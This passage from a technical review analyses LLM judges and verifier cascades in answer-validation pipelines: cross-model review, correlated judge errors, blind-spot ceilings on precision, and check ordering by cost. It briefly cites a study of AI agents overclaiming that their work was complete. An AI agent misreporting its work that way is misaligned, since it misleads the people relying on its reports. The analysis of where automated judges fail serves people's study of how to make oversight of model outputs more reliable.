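Since review takes two model calls, Zhang and Shrestha also tested another use of two calls, in which both models answer separately. A small statistical program, the selector, then picks one answer using features such as length and the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. Compute here means model size multiplied by the number of tokens read and written.

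| Method | Accuracy compared with the stronger model alone | Cost compared with the stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews the weaker | −3.0 points | 2.8 times |
| Weaker model reviews the stronger | −1.6 points | 2.6 times |
| Selector picks between separate answers | +1.2 points | 1.9 times |

A perfect selector would have gained 7.6 points, so the real selector captured about 15% of the possible gain. The real selector also needs labelled questions for training. A rule that needs no labels, picking the answer whose words had the highest probability under the model, scored 3.7 points below the stronger model. A pipeline for unsolved questions would have to train its selector on other questions, and the result might not carry over.

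All the models in this study were open, and nearly all runs had extended reasoning switched off. With it switched on, Qwen3-8B still scored about 3 points lower on 500 mathematics problems when reviewing than when answering separately.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry with stronger commercial models in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, a test on 116 programming problems. Review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised GPT-5.5's pass rate from 71.6% to 89.7%, but Claude alone reached 91.4% at half the cost. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13, which lowered the pass rate to 82.8%.

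### Choosing between discarding, returning and replacing

If one model is clearly stronger and affordable, these results favour having it answer the question without reading a weaker model's draft. Its answer needs a different judge, since judges may overrate their own answers. A clearly weaker reviewer shouldn't rewrite answers. Where the accuracy gap was 14 points or more, 10 of 13 weaker reviewers made the results worse. If the two models are close in strength, the best-supported option is to have them answer separately and use a trained selector to choose between the answers.

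A model's overall strength is only a rough guide to how well it revises answers. Bui and Mai compared two reviewers, GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku-4-5, that had each answered 803 of the same 1,000 questions correctly. Each reviewed the answers of a third model, which had 786 right. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 wrong answers and spoiled 66 right ones, raising the total to 813. Haiku-4-5 corrected 98 but spoiled 122, lowering the total to 762. Designers therefore need to count corrected and spoiled answers on a labelled sample before letting a reviewer change answers.

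Returning an answer works best when the reviewer seldom rejects correct answers and the answer model can fix its mistakes, which it rarely can on very hard questions. In the earlier illustration, the check screens 1,000 answers, of which 50 are correct, and rejects 5 correct answers and 665 wrong ones. If the answer model revises all 670, spoils one of the five correct answers and repairs 1% of the wrong ones, about 11 correct and 659 wrong answers go back through the check. If the check's error rates stay the same, human reviewers receive about 10 more correct answers and 198 more wrong ones. About 5% of this second batch is correct, compared with 14% of the first.

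A revised answer that passes a second check may still be wrong, because the criticism tells the answer model which objection to remove, and the model can remove it without fixing the underlying error. In *ActuBench* (2026), a pipeline that writes actuarial exam questions, roughly three-quarters of the flagged questions passed a second check after one repair, but this doesn't show that the repaired questions were sound.

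When expert time is the main constraint, discarding rejected answers is therefore the better default on very hard questions, even though it loses the five correct answers. If a proof checker or another reliable program does the final check, wrong revisions waste only computing time, and the pipeline can keep generating revisions and fresh attempts until its budget runs out.

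## How much each added check contributes

Designers also have to decide how many checks an answer must pass. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) points out that under a unanimous vote, an extra judgment can only turn acceptances into rejections, so it catches more errors but also rejects more correct answers. Whether another check is worth adding depends mainly on how often the checks make the same mistakes.

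### If the checks err independently

One check multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by *t*/*f*. If a second check's errors have nothing to do with the first one's, it multiplies the ratio by its own *t*/*f*. With *k* such checks, all with the same error rates:

ratio after *k* checks = original ratio × (*t*/*f*)ᵏ

Each check with the illustrative rates from earlier (*t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.3) triples the ratio of right to wrong answers. In a pile that starts with one right answer for every 19 wrong ones, the ratio goes from 1:19 to 3:19, 9:19, 27:19 and so on. Precision rises from 5% to 59% after three checks and 93% after five.

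Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, works with the logarithm of this ratio, so that each check adds log(*t*/*f*) instead of multiplying. The number of checks needed to reach a precision of *q* is then

*k* ≥ [log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) + log((1 − *p*)/*p*)] / log(*t*/*f*)

From a base rate of 5%, the illustrative check would need seven rounds to reach 99% precision and only two more to reach 99.9%. Those nine rounds would keep 39% of the correct answers.

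### If some wrong answers are harder to catch

Aksu left open the case where checks share some of their errors. Han (2026) models this case in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* by giving each wrong answer its own false-accept rate.

Suppose that of 100 wrong answers, 80 are easy to catch and 20 are hard. A check that accepts 15% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones accepts 30% of wrong answers overall.

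| Checks passed | Easy to catch | Hard to catch | Total left | Total if all had a rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 16.2 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 2.7 |

The first check accepts wrong answers at its average rate. But 18 of the 30 it lets through are hard to catch, so the second check accepts 60% of the wrong answers that reach it, and the third accepts more than 80%. These rates rise, even though the check is the same each time, because the errors that remain are increasingly the ones most likely to pass it.

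To turn this into a formula, take a wrong answer with its own false-accept rate *f*. It passes *k* checks with probability *f*ᵏ. The average of *f*ᵏ over all the wrong answers is *m*ₖ, the share of them that passes all *k* checks. In the table, *m*₃ = 0.8 × 0.15³ + 0.2 × 0.9³, or about 0.149. If the checks accept every correct answer, the survivors consist of a share *p* of the original pile that is right and a share (1 − *p*)*m*ₖ that is wrong, so

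precision after *k* checks = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*ₖ)

When every wrong answer has the same rate, the checks are independent and *m*ₖ equals *f*ᵏ. If the rates vary, *m*ₖ is larger than *f*ᵏ from the second check on.

Han measures the variation by the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer, which is (*m*₂ − *m*₁²) / (*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)). The correlation is 0 when all wrong answers are equally easy to catch, and 1 when the check catches each one either every time or never. For the two groups above, it is (0.18 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.43.

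Han's main example has a base rate of 0.5, an average false-accept rate of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3. False-accept rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, instead of falling into two groups. Successive checks then pass 0.300, 0.510, 0.623, 0.694 and 0.742 of the remaining wrong answers. Multiplying these shares gives *m*₅ = 0.049, so precision after five checks is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.049), or 95.3%.

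| Checks | Remaining wrong answers that the last check accepts | Precision if independent | Precision in Han's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 74% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 86% | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, the share of surviving answers that are wrong is 20 times what it would be if the checks were independent, and after ten it is about 3,000 times. Going from ten checks to twenty cuts the number of surviving wrong answers by a factor of only about three.

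The precision of 95% depends on half of the answers being correct at the start. If only 5% are correct at the start, five checks give a precision of 52% in this model, whereas independent checks would give 96%. Reaching 95% would take about 34 checks instead of five.

The earlier calculation for three unanimous judgments also needs correcting because it assumed independent errors. Under that assumption, the illustrative check accepted 2.7% of wrong answers three times in a row, and *t*/*f* was 27. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, that share rises to 9.5% and *t*/*f* falls below 8.

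Han tested the model only on synthetic data. From eight simulated verdicts on each of 4,000 wrong answers, he predicted a precision of 95.4% after five checks, and the true value was 95.3%. This shows that the method can recover a pattern built into the data, but not that real verifier models follow a beta distribution or that one number per answer captures everything their errors have in common.

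### The ceiling set by blind spots

In the beta model, precision keeps creeping towards 100%. With true blind spots, it can't. If the verifier accepts a share *s* of the wrong answers every time, *m*ₖ can never fall below *s*, and precision can never exceed

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

If 10% of wrong answers pass every check, precision cannot exceed 91% when half of the candidate answers are correct, or 34% when 5% are correct. On questions that hard, precision cannot exceed 84% even if 1% of wrong answers pass every check.

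Designers can estimate the correlation fairly easily from a set of answers known to be wrong, with two verdicts on each. These answers should come from the model that the pipeline will screen, since another model's mistakes may be easier or harder for the same verifier to catch.

The ceiling is much harder to estimate. Han simulated one verifier that always accepts a tenth of the wrong answers and another that accepts the same tenth 97% of the time. The first has a ceiling of 91% and the second has none. With five verdicts per answer, the two verifiers' data looked almost identical, and the difference became clear only with 50.

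### When another check lowers precision

Real checks reject some correct answers, unlike the checks described so far, and some correct answers can pass more easily than others. Another check then raises precision only if it accepts a larger share of the remaining correct answers than of the remaining wrong ones.

Han gives an example with the same wrong answers as before and an average true-accept rate of 67%. Precision starts at 50%, rises to 69% after one check and peaks at 78.7% after five. It then falls to 75% after ten and 62% after twenty.

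Later checks accept a larger share of the remaining correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they accept rises faster. The fifth check accepts 75.0% of the remaining correct answers and 74.2% of the remaining wrong ones, so it barely helps. The sixth accepts 76.5% of the correct answers and 77.7% of the wrong ones, so it lowers the proportion of correct answers among those left. By then the pipeline has already rejected more than four-fifths of the correct answers.

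The same thing happens, but later, if every correct answer has a true-accept rate of 0.9. The fifteenth check then has no effect on precision, and each check after that lowers it.

Han suggests that when a pipeline makes a fresh attempt after each rejection, false rejections add time but don't lower precision. That holds only if the rejections don't change the mix of correct and wrong answers that pass. If a check rejects a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones, adding it makes the first answer to pass less likely to be correct, however many attempts the pipeline makes.

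This may have happened when o3 went from three to five verdicts per stage and the UQ pipeline's precision fell, but the counts were too small to confirm it. Han's model also assumes a fresh judgment each time, whereas o3 apparently saw its earlier verdicts.

### How far real judges share errors

The simplest evidence comes from repeating the same check with one judge. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of 774 reports by AI agents eight times, deciding whether the agent had admitted that its work was incomplete. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports. The judge was consistent, so the seven extra checks rarely changed the result, whether the first verdict was right or wrong.

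Nie and colleagues also tested separate verdicts from o3 using only the correctness prompt, and their exam had an answer key. These counts follow from their percentages:

| Verdicts, all favourable | Correct answers accepted, of 65 | Wrong answers accepted, of 435 | Wrong answers accepted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 (50%) | 114 (26%) | 26% |
| 3 | 16 (25%) | 39 (9.0%) | 1.8% |
| 5 | 9 (14%) | 25 (5.8%) | 0.1% |

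The verdicts are far from independent here. Han's formula, fitted to the first two rows, gives a correlation of about 0.36 and predicts that about 22 wrong answers would pass five verdicts, compared with the 25 that did. This is encouraging, but one small experiment can't settle whether the formula has the right shape.

#### Nine judges, about two votes

Using several models instead of one helps less than people might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority choice of 100 people.

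The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

If more judges of the same kind were added, the number would approach 1/0.39, or about 2.6. A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

Unanimous verdicts matter more for a validation pipeline. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

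Many of the items are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But ambiguity doesn't explain them all, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. On a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, they were worth 2.0.

#### Models checking their own errors

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and recorded how often the model still reached the right answer. For 14 open models without extended reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of a user's errors would recover from 28% of the same errors in its own text. Han cites this paper but misreports the 64.5% as the share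 of models' own errors that survive self-checking.

The models could often correct the error when it came from someone else, so the gap Tsui calls a "self-correction blind spot" is not a blind spot in the sense used here. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the gap, and reasoning models had little or no gap even without it. A pipeline that shows the answer to the verifier in a new prompt should also avoid most of the gap.

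Errors that the models made naturally are closer to what a pipeline faces. When Tsui presented these errors as coming from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So this framing helped the models catch some errors they could have fixed earlier, but they still missed about nine in ten. Tsui can't tell how many of the misses were due to a lack of knowledge.

### Why a different kind of check adds more

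In the example with 100 wrong answers, 30 passed the first check, and 18 of those were hard to catch. Repeating the check would leave 18 wrong answers. A new check that also accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, but tends to miss different ones, would leave 9.

The UQ figures show a similar contrast. Giving the o3 pipeline two more verdicts per stage removed 6 correct answers and only 4 of the 49 wrong ones. Requiring approval from Gemini 2.5 Pro as well as the o3 pipeline also removed 6 correct answers, but it removed 25 of the wrong ones.

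Lu and colleagues found that verifiers improved accuracy most when they judged answers from another model family, and least when they judged their own. The benefit shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Models that were better at solving problems also tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves and their own family.

One likely reason is that recent models already check their work while writing, so any mistakes left in their answers are ones this checking missed. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

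Judges from different companies can still make similar errors. In Kohli's experiment, pairs of judges from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for pairs from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using only the best judge from each of the seven families gave fewer effective votes than using all nine judges.

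Adding a check may not help even when it uses a different type of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", which are cheaper and faster at scoring text against set criteria. On 84 cases where one decision model was confidently wrong, language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 50.3%. Some of those cases may be mislabeled, which would make every good judge appear to make the same mistake.

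Evidence that doesn't come from a model's judgment is a better way to avoid shared errors. In the compiler-test pipeline described earlier, compiling and running the code stopped 142 of the 302 damaged OpenACC files that the model judge had accepted. Checks like these, or a search for cited references, can be weak overall but still valuable late in a pipeline if they catch many of the errors that earlier checks missed.

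### What the checks cost and which should go first

If the three checks in a pipeline cost *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃, and the first two pass shares *r*₁ and *r*₂ of the answers they receive, the expected cost per candidate answer is

*c*₁ + *r*₁*c*₂ + *r*₁*r*₂*c*₃

To find the cheapest order for two checks A and B, compare both options. Running A first costs *c*ᴀ + *r*ᴀ*c*ʙ, and running B first costs *c*ʙ + *r*ʙ*c*ᴀ. Rearranging shows that A should go first when

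*c*ᴀ / (1 − *r*ᴀ) < *c*ʙ / (1 − *r*ʙ)

A check's cost per rejection is its cost divided by the share of answers it rejects. Checks with a lower cost per rejection should run first. With more than two checks, the same ordering works as long as each check's pass rate doesn't depend on which checks ran before it.

For example, a format check that costs 1 unit and rejects 10% of answers has a cost per rejection of 10. A model judge that costs 100 units and rejects 67% has a cost per rejection of about 150. Running the format check first costs 91 units per answer, while running the judge first costs just over 100. If the format check rejected only 0.5% of answers, its cost per rejection would be 200, so it should go second.

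When checks share errors, each check's pass rate depends on its place in the order, so designers have to measure it on answers that have passed the earlier checks. In Han's example, the first check needs about 1.4 judgments for each wrong answer it removes, the fifth needs 3.9 and the tenth needs 6.9.

Aksu also proposes choosing checks by comparing their gain in log(*t*/*f*) per unit of cost. In Han's example, the first check adds 1.20 (in natural logarithms) and the fifth repetition adds 0.30. A new source of evidence as selective as the first check would therefore be worth up to four times the cost of that fifth repetition.

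#### The cost of human review

Suppose an automated judgment costs $0.10 and having an expert read an answer costs $50. There are 1,000 answers, of which 50 are correct. The check accepts 90% of correct answers each time, and its errors on wrong answers follow Han's example.

| Checks | Correct answers left | Wrong answers left | Automated cost | Human cost | Total cost per correct answer found |
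|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 950 | $0 | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 45 | 285 | $100 | $16,500 | $370 |
| 3 | 36 | 91 | $150 | $6,400 | $180 |
| 5 | 30 | 47 | $170 | $3,800 | $135 |
| 10 | 17 | 17 | $200 | $1,700 | $110 |

The automated checks cost almost nothing here, so the main drawback of adding more is losing correct answers. Going from five checks to ten saves about $2,000 but loses 12 correct answers, or roughly $170 saved for each one lost. If a solved problem is worth more than that, stopping at five is better, even though ten checks give higher precision and a lower cost per correct answer.

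A pipeline doesn't have to run its most resource-intensive check on every answer that passes the earlier ones. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies systems that sometimes rely only on a less intensive check and sometimes call a more intensive one. It tracks wrong acceptances, wrong rejections and how often the system needs the more intensive check. Keeping both error rates low may require calling that check more often.

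#### Coarse checks before fine ones

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested a pipeline that runs quick checks first. A verifier model reads the whole proof, then each half, then smaller pieces, and the pipeline rejects the proof as soon as a round finds an error. Later rounds need more compute but only process the remaining proofs.

On 1,000 olympiad solutions graded by people, added checking reduced GPT-5-mini's false-accept rate from about 34% to 18%, while its true-accept rate fell from 92% to 85%. The real loss of correct proofs may be smaller. A review of 20 supposedly correct proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected found that 10 contained critical errors the human graders had missed. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 such rejections were nonsense.

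The team also used the method to guide Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model scored 22 out of 42 points using 985,000 tokens, while a version with 12 repeated checks of the whole proof scored 17 using 1.31 million. Six problems are too few to establish a difference in score, but the result fits the idea that checking a proof in different ways is more useful than repeating the same check.

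### What changes with a stronger answer model

A stronger answer model's errors are often harder to catch, which raises *m*ₖ, and repeating the check magnifies the effect. The table applies Han's formula to the false-accept rates from Zhou and colleagues (32% for a weak model and 83% for a strong one), assuming a correlation of 0.3 for both.

| Checks | Weak model's wrong answers that pass | Strong model's wrong answers that pass | Strong divided by weak |
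|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 83% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 11% | 66% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 58% | 10.3 |

If the checks accept every correct answer and the weak model is right 40% of the time, the strong model has to be right 63% of the time to match the weak model's precision after one check, and 87% of the time to match it after five. Adding checks therefore raises the weak model's precision far more than the strong model's.

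A moderate difference in how convincing two models' errors are can also become a very large difference in pass rate over several stages. This could explain some of the gap between o3-pro and Claude Opus 4 on the unsolved questions, where every accepted answer had received nine approvals from the same judge.

The 83% comes from a lenient verifier, and nobody has measured the correlation for either model. The correlation could well be higher for the strong model if more of its errors come from false beliefs that the verifier shares. A designer who switches to a stronger answer model should therefore measure the checks again on a new sample of its wrong answers, because the old estimate of *m*ₖ is based on mistakes that the new model may no longer make.
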